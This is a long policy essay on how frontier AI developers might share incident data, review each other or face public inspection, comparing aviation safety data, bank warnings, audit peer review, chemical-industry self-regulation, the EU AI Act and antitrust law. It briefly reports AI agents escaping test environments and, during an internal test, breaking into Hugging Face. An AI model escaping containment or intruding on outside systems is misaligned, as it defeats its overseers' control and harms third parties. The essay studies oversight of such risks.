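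One early study looked at a rise in false or overcautious ground-proximity alarms in Northern California. Analysts used the results to find other places in the country where the alarms were going off often, and ASIAS reports that its work on these alarms led to three industry-wide safety measures. In 2014 the joint safety team adopted its first measures based on ASIAS data alone, without an accident or incident to prompt them, to address aircraft straying from their departure routes. In 2022 ASIAS helped change the approach to a runway in Denver, where aircraft landing side by side had been setting off one another's collision alarms. Many of these encounters involved two airlines, each of which would have had data only on its own aircraft.

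It is less clear how much the confidential data added. The joint team had identified 76 safety measures since 2007, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General traced only five of them to that data. According to The Washington Times (2013), however, the FAA's H. Clayton Foushee told the auditors that the system had helped officials adopt 16 major safety initiatives. Both counts come from the programme's first six years, when many airlines were still joining.

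The data also had gaps. Flight recordings covered about 41 per cent of airline operations, and one airline captured 60 to 75 per cent of its monthly data because it didn't have enough maintenance staff to download the rest. Airlines put similar reports into different categories. MITRE could translate the categories, but neither it nor the FAA could make an airline send better data.

AI developers would start from a worse position because they have no common definition of an incident, and nobody outside the companies has data like radar tracks to compare with their reports.

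### Traffic-light rules for urgent warnings

Averages are little help against a new threat, so banks and other financial companies share warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which the industry set up in 1999. A bank that discovers a new kind of cyberattack can report it to the centre, anonymously if it prefers. The centre alerts its other members, who can look for signs of the same attack on their own systems.

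The sender marks each warning with a colour to show how widely recipients may share it. In the standard version of this traffic-light protocol, red information is only for its individual recipients. Recipients may share amber information with colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, although a stricter grade of amber excludes clients. They may share green information within the wider professional community but not publicly, and information marked clear with anyone. The system depends on recipients following these instructions.

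Suppose an AI developer found that its agents could escape from a widely used type of test environment. It could send an amber warning to its rivals' security staff that day, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and mark the information clear once the manufacturer had fixed the flaw.

Banks, however, give away little when they describe an attack by a common enemy, whereas an AI developer would often be describing something its own model had done. To explain how the agent escaped, the developer might have to reveal what the model could do and how the company had trained it, details that might interest a competitor more than the warning.

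### Why an average of three gives so much away

Pooling protects airlines partly because there are so many of them. Suppose only three AI labs report their incidents to a go-between each quarter. They report 4, 9 and 20, and the go-between publishes only the mean, 11. Anyone can multiply 11 by 3 to get the total of 33, and each lab can then subtract its own figure to get the combined total for the other two.

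| Lab | Its own incidents | Total for the other two | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 29 | At least one rival had 15 or more |
| B | 9 | 24 | At least one rival had 12 or more |
| C | 20 | 13 | Neither rival had more than 13, so C had the most |

If A and B share their figures, they can subtract their combined 13 from 33 to find that C had exactly 20. If B mentions its nine incidents in a public safety report, A can do the same calculation without B's help. ASIAS lists 45 commercial airlines as members, so if all of them contributed to an average, 44 would have to combine their figures to expose the last one.

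Changes in membership cause further leaks. If a fourth lab submitted its figure late and the go-between reissued the mean as 12, the total would rise from 33 to 48, and everyone would know that the newcomer had reported 15. If C left the scheme, A and B could each calculate the other's figure from the next average.

A go-between could publish a range instead. If it reported only that the mean was between 10 and 20, A would know that its rivals had between 26 and 56 incidents in total, which is too vague to embarrass either of them. But the mean could then rise from 11 to 19 without the labs noticing.

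Delaying the reports would also help protect trade secrets, because rivals can learn little about this year's models from last year's figures. But delayed reports would arrive too late to prevent much. A report on the Hugging Face break-in published a year later, for instance, would have been of little use to other developers.

The go-between could also publish a pass or fail result instead of numbers, such as whether each lab can stop a runaway agent within ten minutes. If all three labs pass, none of them learns by how much the others passed. If the go-between announces one failure without naming the lab, the lab that failed knows that both its rivals passed, and each of those rivals knows that one of the other two failed. The labs would also have to agree on the pass mark, and would be tempted to choose one that they all already met. A lab that passed would learn nothing about how to improve.

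Even a perfectly secret count could mislead. Lab C may have counted 20 incidents because it is careless, or because it has the best monitoring and the other two labs miss most of theirs. Publishing the figures could discourage labs from looking hard for incidents. The same bias affects voluntary reports from airline staff, so MITRE treats them as signs of possible risk and uses them alongside data that doesn't depend on voluntary reporting. A go-between for AI would do better to inspect how a lab monitors for incidents than to count the incidents the lab finds.

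### What a clean team could check at an AI lab

A clean team drawn from several labs would be most useful for questions with short answers, such as whether one employee can copy a model's weights without a colleague's approval, whether anyone reviews alerts from internal models at the weekend, and whether the host lab ran its tests for dangerous capabilities on the version it later deployed. The team could read the relevant logs and reports on the host's premises, take no copies, and write a page of conclusions for independent lawyers to check. The other labs might learn only that the host's protection against theft met an agreed standard and that its monitoring did not.

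A clean team would be less useful for telling Anthropic whether a competitor was about to catch up, which Anthropic needs to know to keep its promise to delay. Lawyers can remove the details from a report on that question, but the competitor needs to keep the answer itself secret, because even a bare "yes" would warn every rival that a powerful model was on its way.

Staffing a clean team would be harder than in a merger. Intertek's agreement normally excludes research and development staff from competing areas. At an AI developer, those are often the only people who can tell a serious test of a dangerous capability from a weak one. Security engineers and compliance staff could probably serve more easily, since they have less influence over the next model. To judge the tests, the companies might have to use researchers who had recently left for a university or were willing to join the go-between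 for several years.

A year away from competing work is a long time in a field whose methods change within months. Few ambitious researchers would volunteer, and their employers would be reluctant to lend the best ones. One advantage of the long absence is that much of what a member had seen would be out of date by the time she returned.

This rule also removes one of the main benefits of peer review, that visitors take good ideas back to their employers. A clean team member who saw how a rival sealed its test environments and used that knowledge to improve her employer's would be breaking her agreement. The go-between could publish general advice after lawyers had cleared it, but such cautious advice would be much less useful than a colleague who had seen the method work.

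Intertek and EQT each pay their own costs. If AI labs did the same, each would pay its own staff to inspect other companies and could save money by sending few or junior people. They could pay fees to the go-between instead, but then it would depend on a handful of clients, any of which could threaten to stop paying. ASIAS avoids this because the FAA funds it. Public money would probably be the best option for AI as well, provided the labs believed the government could not read their files.

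### When the go-between fails

A go-between that stored every lab's secrets would be an obvious target for thieves. Mercor, a contractor that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, reportedly suffered a data breach in 2026. Mercor is a commercial supplier, not a safety body, and a break-in there doesn't prove that any developer learned a rival's secrets. But it illustrates how a single weakness at a shared contractor can expose material from several developers at once, however well they guard their own systems.

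The best protection is for the go-between to hold as little as possible. Airlines remove names before they send data to MITRE, although this would do less for AI labs, which are few enough to recognise one another from the data. A clean team can read documents on site without taking them away. Contracts help a little. Hargreaves Lansdown's agreement made each bidder responsible for leaks by its own people, and allowed the company to seek damages and court orders. But a court can't make a rival forget a training method, and it would be hard to prove that a researcher's idea came from an inspection two years earlier.

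The companies could also gain too much control over what the go-between may reveal. Airlines sit on the board that oversees all use of ASIAS data, and in 2013 most FAA inspectors could not see the confidential data or even the trends drawn from it. The FAA had planned to share those trends with inspectors by December 2010, but postponed this until December 2015. In a survey by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 74 per cent of the responding inspectors and analysts who knew of the system thought national trends would improve their oversight.

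Foushee, who ran the FAA's office of audit and evaluation, said the agency needed the secrecy to get airlines to turn over information, The Washington Times reported. He was probably right, but the secrecy also means the FAA's own inspectors can't use the most valuable data from a system the agency pays for. AI developers would surely ask for similar terms.

Collecting data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it, either. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that existing data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, but that the FAA neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.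 In her testimony as the board's chair, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) listed a lack of proactive data sharing among the safety issues. The investigators blamed the FAA and the Army for these failures. By the time of the collision, ASIAS had been running for more than 17 years, and it had begun studying the risk of midair collisions in 2008.

Relying on one body also means relying on its judgement. If its test misses dangerous capabilities, every lab will be falsely reassured, whereas rivals who ran their own tests might disagree and discover the mistake. The labs could hire a second go-between to check the first, but that would give another organisation access to their secrets.

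A private go-between also can't force a company to take part. If a company refuses to show it a file, the go-between can tell the other members about the refusal, but it can't obtain the file.

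## The case for public inspectors, and the record of audit firms and chemical makers

A public inspector with legal powers can demand a file that a company would refuse to show a go-between. Supporters of state inspection also think rivals have the wrong motives to inspect each other. INPO's founders shared a reputation, which gave them a reason to find the weakest plants but also to keep quiet about what they found. If the public judges an industry as a whole, a company that exposes a rival's failings damages its own reputation and invites stricter laws for everyone. The reviewer will also soon be reviewed itself, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

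AI developers would feel the same pressure. An OpenAI engineer who found Anthropic's monitoring inadequate might well wonder how a visitor from Anthropic would judge OpenAI's.

American audit firms and chemical companies policed themselves for years. Researchers have tested the results in more detail than anyone has for nuclear power, because they had hundreds of firms to compare.

### How audit firms reviewed one another

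Companies listed on American stock markets must have an outside firm audit their accounts. After accounting scandals and congressional hearings in the 1970s, the profession's own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), took charge of checking the auditors. Members that audited listed companies had to undergo a peer review every three years.

According to *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005), an audit firm could ask the AICPA for a review team, use an association of accounting firms, or pick another audit firm to do the review. More than 90 per cent of the firms in the sample picked another firm. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other.

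Reviewers focused on how a firm controlled the quality of its work. They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers to see, for instance, whether the firm stayed independent of its clients and assigned audits to people with the right training. They did not redo the audits, so a firm could hide problems by tidying its paperwork and coaching its staff.

At the end, the reviewers issued an opinion on the whole firm. The opinion was clean if they found no significant weaknesses. If the weaknesses were significant but not serious, the opinion was "unmodified" and came with a list of them. Serious weaknesses led to a modified opinion, and very serious ones to an adverse opinion. The AICPA published the opinions, whereas INPO keeps its ratings from the public.

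### Deloitte's verdict on Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. According to Accountancy Age's *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001), Deloitte & Touche, another of the five, had just finished a peer review of Andersen and wanted to do more work on the issues raised by Enron's collapse. It extended the review to the Houston office that had audited Enron.

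Deloitte reviewed 240 of Andersen's audits from the year to 31 August 2001 and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. This time it criticised some of the firm's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees, but still gave an unmodified overall opinion, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002). Andersen announced the result around the turn of the year and shortly afterwards admitted that it had shredded documents about its work for Enron.

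A review of a large firm's quality controls can miss a disastrous audit even when everyone acts in good faith. But by the time Deloitte finished its review, everyone knew which audit to worry about, and the profession's Public Oversight Board had sent three or four of its own auditors to watch the review.

An earlier review of KPMG is stronger evidence against peer review, because the reviewers did find the problems. In 1999 PricewaterhouseCoopers found that KPMG had violated auditing standards many times. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, thought five of the audits should have been declared invalid because KPMG had conflicts of interest. The SEC's chief accountant reportedly wrote in a letter that the findings were the worst for a large firm in 15 years.

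These details come from the finance magazine CFO, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report on an unpublished SEC draft. According to that report, exhibits to the draft showed that the five largest firms often found major flaws in one another's audits but gave one another high marks in public. If so, the reviewers had enough expertise to find the problems.

The SEC's record here is also poor. CNN (2002) quoted a spokeswoman as saying the study "just petered out" when Harvey Pitt became chairman. Pitt had worked as a lawyer for all five firms, although CNN had no specific information that he cancelled the study.

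### A public board takes over

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after large frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The old Public Oversight Board had already voted in January to close, and did so on 1 May, according to its *POB Annual Report* (2002). The AICPA had funded the old board, and at one point withdrew the money in a dispute over how much authority the board should have.

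The PCAOB does not depend in this way on the firms it inspects. Listed companies pay for it through a compulsory fee, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Its inspections began in May 2004. Peer review continued for audits of private companies.

| | Peer review of listed companies' auditors | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | Usually the firm under review | The PCAOB |
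| Who employed them | Usually another audit firm | The PCAOB |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with at least 100 listed clients, every three years for others |
| What the public saw | An overall opinion, with weaknesses in both audits and quality controls | Faults in individual audits, but criticism of quality controls only if the firm failed to fix the problem within 12 months |

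### Did peer reviews tell clients anything?

Hilary and Lennox tested whether clients responded to peer reviews or ignored them as favours between colleagues. They used 1,001 reviews issued between 1997 and 2003, leaving out Andersen's because it finished as the Enron scandal was breaking, and counted the listed clients each firm gained and lost in the following year. Firms with clean opinions gained about 3.5 per cent on average, and firms with modified or adverse opinions lost about 6.8 per cent. Client numbers hardly changed at firms with lesser weaknesses.

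Clients seem to have learned something new from the reviews, rather than just leaving firms they already knew to be bad. Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinions and client numbers in the year before publication. They also found that only the weaknesses a client could not have noticed without the review predicted gains and losses of clients.

Another result goes against the theory that rivals protect one another. Reviewers who competed with the firm under review, because both were national firms or had offices near each other, gave harsher opinions than reviewers who didn't. The result mostly describes small firms, since only seven in the sample were national, and it doesn't establish whether competitors were more honest or just less kind.

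Serious criticism was rare, however. Only 41 of the 1,001 opinions were modified or adverse, and Hilary and Lennox accept that reviewers may have missed serious problems.

Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found stronger evidence of gaming. They extended the data to 1,982 peer reviews and looked at firms with two reviews in a row. Of the 26 firms that received a modified or adverse opinion, 18 changed their reviewer, compared with 283 of 881 (about a third) after a better opinion. Once PCAOB inspections began, the firms with the worst peer reviews were the most likely to leave the peer review programme. A firm cannot choose its PCAOB inspector, and it can avoid inspection only by giving up audits of listed companies.

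Lennox and Pittman then repeated the earlier test on 545 PCAOB reports issued up to the end of 2007. The number of faults in a report did not predict whether the firm would gain or lose clients. Among firms with several reported faults, 32 per cent gained clients and 34 per cent lost them. Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference from the peer-review results to what the PCAOB withholds. Clients had reacted to the overall opinion and the quality-control weaknesses in peer reviews. Under secrecy rules that Congress wrote into the Act, the PCAOB publishes no overall opinion and, in most cases, no quality-control weaknesses.

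This shows that clients learned less from the new reports, but not whether the inspections were any good. An inspector can improve a firm in private, as INPO tries to do. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared the PCAOB's reports and peer review opinions with signs of poor auditing, such as the chance that a client would later have to correct its accounts. The PCAOB's reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones, but the study found no evidence that peer review opinions did. But Lennox and Pittman cite research, based on an insurer's private records, which found that audit firms with bad peer reviews did overwork their staff and take on risky clients.

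The PCAOB evidently trusted the peer reviews to some extent, since it seems to have started with the firms that had done poorly in them. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that already had a peer review, 12 per cent had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3 per cent in 2005 and none after that.

The accounting evidence gives good reason not to let a company choose its own inspector, and to be suspicious when the people who find the faults also award the public grade. It doesn't show that inspection by competitors is worthless. With only a few AI developers, a ban on reciprocal reviews would not help much. If lab A reviewed B, B reviewed C and C reviewed A, all three would still know that one harsh report could set off others.

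### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, was weaker than the auditors' because nobody outside a company checked its compliance for the first decade. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, less than half the share ten years earlier. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required its members to take part.

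King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes Responsible Care as having ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste and emissions but did not specify by how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so over Responsible Care.

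King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law requires factories to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. They used reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products. Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with. The industry cleaned up faster after 1990 because non-members sped up, while members kept improving at about their old pace.

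In some of King and Lenox's models, members of the programme improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they urge caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not help. They suggest that membership may have made careless companies look like careful ones.

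Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that polluted more may have been more likely to join, and in a simple comparison their existing pollution would look like an effect of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore predicted membership from facts such as whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. Membership still raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year.

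The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the harm from pollution falls mostly on the neighbours. Companies would then willingly learn from one another how to prevent explosions, but sign the pollution code without doing much to follow it. AI developers face both types of risk. Each loses heavily if someone steals its model weights, so advice from peers on security could work well without enforcement. The pollution results are more relevant to the risk that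 a model helps a stranger build a weapon, because that harm would fall mainly on other people.

### What outside certification added

The industry tightened the programme in the early 2000s. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered King and Lenox's research by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Outside certification of the management system followed in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report as saying that his work with Lenox directly helped the programme improve. He also notes that the more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance.

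The certificates' effect is doubtful. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported preliminary results showing that emissions from members' plants fell relative to other chemical plants after certification began. But members' emissions were higher than other companies' throughout, and their rate of decline did not change relative to the others. Another draft of the study found no statistically significant effect.

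The chemical industry's record is a strong argument against letting companies assess themselves, but a weaker one for state inspection, because the certifiers were private. The government's most useful contribution was arguably making emissions data compulsory. Without that data, the association's claims of success would have been hard to dispute. Nobody has comparable data for AI developers.

### What governments can do at AI developers now

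Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI are the closest thing the largest developers have to public inspectors. Their technical staff test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. They get access through agreements with the companies, and neither has a general power to demand a model or stop its release. An agreement can give evaluators more than the public gets, such as a version of the model without some of its safeguards. But a developer that dislikes the questions can stop cooperating, which an American audit firm with listed clients cannot do.

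The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, and has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can then require safety measures, or restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

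The Act also requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties are similar to the rules for a clean team, but the company cannot veto the inspectors or withhold a document because it is embarrassing.

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. AI developers had their worst trouble this summer at that stage, when agents running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. A developer whose models are already on sale in Europe has continuing duties to manage serious risks, but it is uncertain how far the Commission could use those duties to examine an unreleased model. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models mainly cover documents and access to the model. They do not clearly extend to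 watching staff respond to a drill, which a peer review team could do.

California legislators have considered using private inspectors under public supervision. The original 2025 version of a bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence might persuade developers to volunteer. But if several certifiers competed for their business, much as audit firms did, developers could choose a lenient one. A related 2025 bill, AB 1405, proposed making AI auditors enrol with a state agency that would take complaints about them. That would make it easier to expose a bad auditor, though developers might still choose and pay their own auditors.

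### Staff, leaks and consent

A common objection is that governments can't hire people skilled enough to inspect a frontier developer. Accountants had the same worry about the PCAOB. Lennox and Pittman quote the accounting scholar Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, who argued that peer reviews had used practising audit partners with current knowledge, and that the PCAOB gave up some of this expertise to look more independent. The PCAOB answered that its inspectors had spent an average of 12 years in the profession. It could recruit them partly because it is not a government agency and is not funded by general taxation.

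A similar levy on AI developers could pay for inspectors at something closer to industry salaries. Some researchers will also move for reasons other than pay. Britain's institute, for example, hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Keeping inspectors' knowledge current is harder. Twelve years of experience stays useful for a long time in auditing, but an AI researcher who left a lab two years ago may not know how it now trains its models. Short secondments would help, but they would bring back some of the divided loyalty that public inspection is meant to avoid.

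Public inspectors also leak confidential information. KPMG hired a former PCAOB employee and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board was about to inspect, so its staff could go back over the paperwork first. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in internal training exams. The leaks came from people who were moving, or hoping to move, from the PCAOB to better-paid jobs at KPMG. Inspectors of AI developers would face the same temptation with larger salaries on offer, and they would know things that a rival lab would pay for. Banning them from joining a developer for a year or two, as Intertek's clean team agreement does, would reduce the risk but would also put off recruits.

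Developers have another reason to worry about the state: it is not always neutral. Governments buy AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and a company might reasonably ask whether officials who came to check its safeguards would also pass on what its next model could do. The EU's duty to request only what is necessary partly addresses this concern. Separating the inspectors from the agencies that buy AI would also help.

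The British and American institutes are weak because they depend on consent, but this comes from how governments set them up, and legislators can change it. An audit firm accepts PCAOB inspection because it cannot audit American listed companies without registering. The EU uses access to its market in much the same way. This kind of pressure has limits across borders. For more than a decade, China prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting Chinese audit firms whose clients had shares listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar those clients from American exchanges, and in December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access. The threat worked because the Chinese companies wanted American investors. An AI developer that neither sold its models in America or Europe nor raised money there would have much less to lose by keeping inspectors out.

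## The case for keeping rivals apart, and what competition law allows

People who would rather keep AI developers apart point out that a peer review scheme would give three or four dominant companies what a cartel needs: regular meetings between their staff, a reason to discuss unreleased models, and a way for each company to confirm that the others are keeping their promises.

Cartels often collapse because their members cheat. If four companies agree to sell less, each can profit by secretly selling more, so they need a way to watch one another. AI developers would probably be more tempted to agree on timing than on prices. Each spends heavily on its next model partly because it expects its rivals to release a better one. If they all waited six months, they could keep selling their current models and save much of that money. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a delay from a genuine safety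 pause, because the companies would announce both in the same words.

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of using a joint research programme on pollution to delay cleaner cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over technical meetings with Daimler about a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. The three companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

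The diesel case is an awkward precedent for AI developers because the companies had met to work on a real environmental problem. A shared standard for monitoring AI agents could similarly become a level that no lab tries to exceed, because once every lab met it, none would have to worry about a rival offering something better.

Safety standards can also keep out newcomers. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, which were losing business to plastic pipe, recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic in its model electrical code. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court later held that they could be sued for it under antitrust law. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, applies the argument to AI: a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model has some influence over when a competitor's model can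 pass it. An expensive test would also be a heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, worries that the labs are requesting an antitrust exemption to shield themselves from competition. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

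On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier.

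Hardly anyone wants complete separation, though, and most of the dispute is about which contacts are dangerous. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, opposes an exemption because he thinks the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety.

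The case for separation also assumes that competition makes products safer, which is often true when customers can see differences in safety. But customers choosing between ChatGPT and Claude can't compare how well the two companies contain their agents during testing. Competition may encourage a company to save time on precautions like these by taking fewer of them.

### Agreements that are illegal whatever their purpose

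The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

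A joint pause in AI development closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. A court might still decline to condemn it per se, since judges sometimes apply the rule of reason to unfamiliar types of arrangement, but the labs could still lose under that rule. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, so a defendant can't escape it by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

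AI labs would therefore need to show that their pause helped competition, not only that it might have prevented a disaster. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because a successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies approve of the pause.

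Section 1 applies only to agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic could each hold back models this autumn without breaking it if each decided independently. Courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because rivals behave alike.

Public offers that depend on what rivals do are harder to classify. The FTC has used a different statute to pursue companies for inviting competitors to collude, even when nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher whose chief executive had used an investor call to tell a rival how the two companies could end a price war. Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did so has a similar form, but it concerned safety rather than prices.

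### When sharing information is enough

Companies can also break the law by exchanging information, even without an agreement on how to use it. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had shared the prices they charged particular customers. The exchange tended to stabilise prices, even though none of the companies had promised to charge the same.

The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that exchanges of information between competitors are not always illegal, and that judges must consider the structure of the market and the type of information. The risk to competition is greatest when a few companies dominate the market and the information is recent, private and specific to one company. Information about future plans is especially sensitive.

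Frontier AI has few leading companies, so what they tell one another can strongly affect how they compete. Google could warn OpenAI about a flaw in a test environment they both use without revealing much about its own plans. But if Google revealed when it will release its next model, OpenAI would know how long it could delay its own release without falling behind.

For about 30 years, companies had a rule of thumb for exchanging information lawfully. The Justice Department and the FTC wrote it in the 1990s for hospitals and other healthcare providers that shared figures on prices, costs and wages, and other industries borrowed it. The agencies would not normally challenge an exchange in this "safety zone", which required a third party to run the exchange and the data to be more than three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each statistic, with none accounting for more than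 25 per cent of it, and no individual firm's figures could be identifiable.

Three or four leading AI labs would have failed the test, which required at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25 per cent of the total. With three contributors, at least one must account for a third or more. Four could meet the 25 per cent limit only by contributing exactly equal amounts, and would still be one firm short. A minimum of five makes it harder to work out a rival's figures by subtraction, which is easy with an average of three.

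Including more developers might have solved the problem of numbers, but not the problem of delay, since a warning about escaping agents is of little use after three months. But the labs wouldn't have needed the safety zone for such a warning, because the agencies designed it for exchanges of prices and costs, and an exchange outside it was not automatically illegal. Its protection would have mattered more if the labs had wanted to compare their safety spending.

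The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Officials argued that modern software could extract more from old, combined data than the agencies had foreseen in the 1990s. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included a separate safety zone for partners with a combined share of no more than 20 per cent of any affected market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. The leading AI labs' combined share would almost certainly have exceeded that limit.

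### Go-betweens in court

Companies can't avoid these rules simply by sharing data through an intermediary. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected figures on prices, costs and output from American meat processors and sold them back as detailed reports. The department alleged that Agri Stats's customers accounted for more than 90 per cent of the country's broiler chicken sales and that the company refused to sell the reports to meat buyers. In separate lawsuits, buyers alleged that processors could work out which company the figures came from, even though the reports gave no names.

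Agri Stats denied breaking the law. In May 2024 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss the government's case, which means that the exchange could violate section 1 if the allegations were true, even though the information passed through an intermediary.

Agri Stats showed processors how they ranked against others, much as INPO shows chief executives how their plants rank. But a price ranking gives the processor with the lowest prices a reason to raise them, while a safety ranking would give the AI lab with the weakest protection for its model weights a reason to improve it. A go-between that ranked labs on safety would therefore be easier to defend than Agri Stats, as long as it didn't also report what each lab spent.

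Courts have recently considered similar questions about pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a federal appeals court's July ruling that revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through a shared program. The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the program current, private data on prices and occupancy. In 2025, another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels.

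According to *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a review of recent cases by the law firm Mayer Brown, both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A go-between for AI developers would pool such information by design, so it would be wise to refuse anything about prices, costs or future products.

### The European rules

AI developers with customers in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Hua and Belfield note that fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover and that private claims can cost far more than the fine. A scheme that American labs ran entirely from California could still fall under European law if it affected trade in the EU.

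The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, are stricter than American law about some exchanges of information. The Commission can treat an exchange as illegal by its nature, even if it happened at a single meeting, without showing that it affected the market. Its examples include exchanges about future prices, production capacity, and features of future products that matter to consumers.

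The Commission also presumes that a company that receives such information and continues to compete will use it, unless the company publicly distances itself from the exchange. An engineer who learned during a peer inspection what a rival's next model could do might therefore create a legal risk for her employer, even if she told no one.

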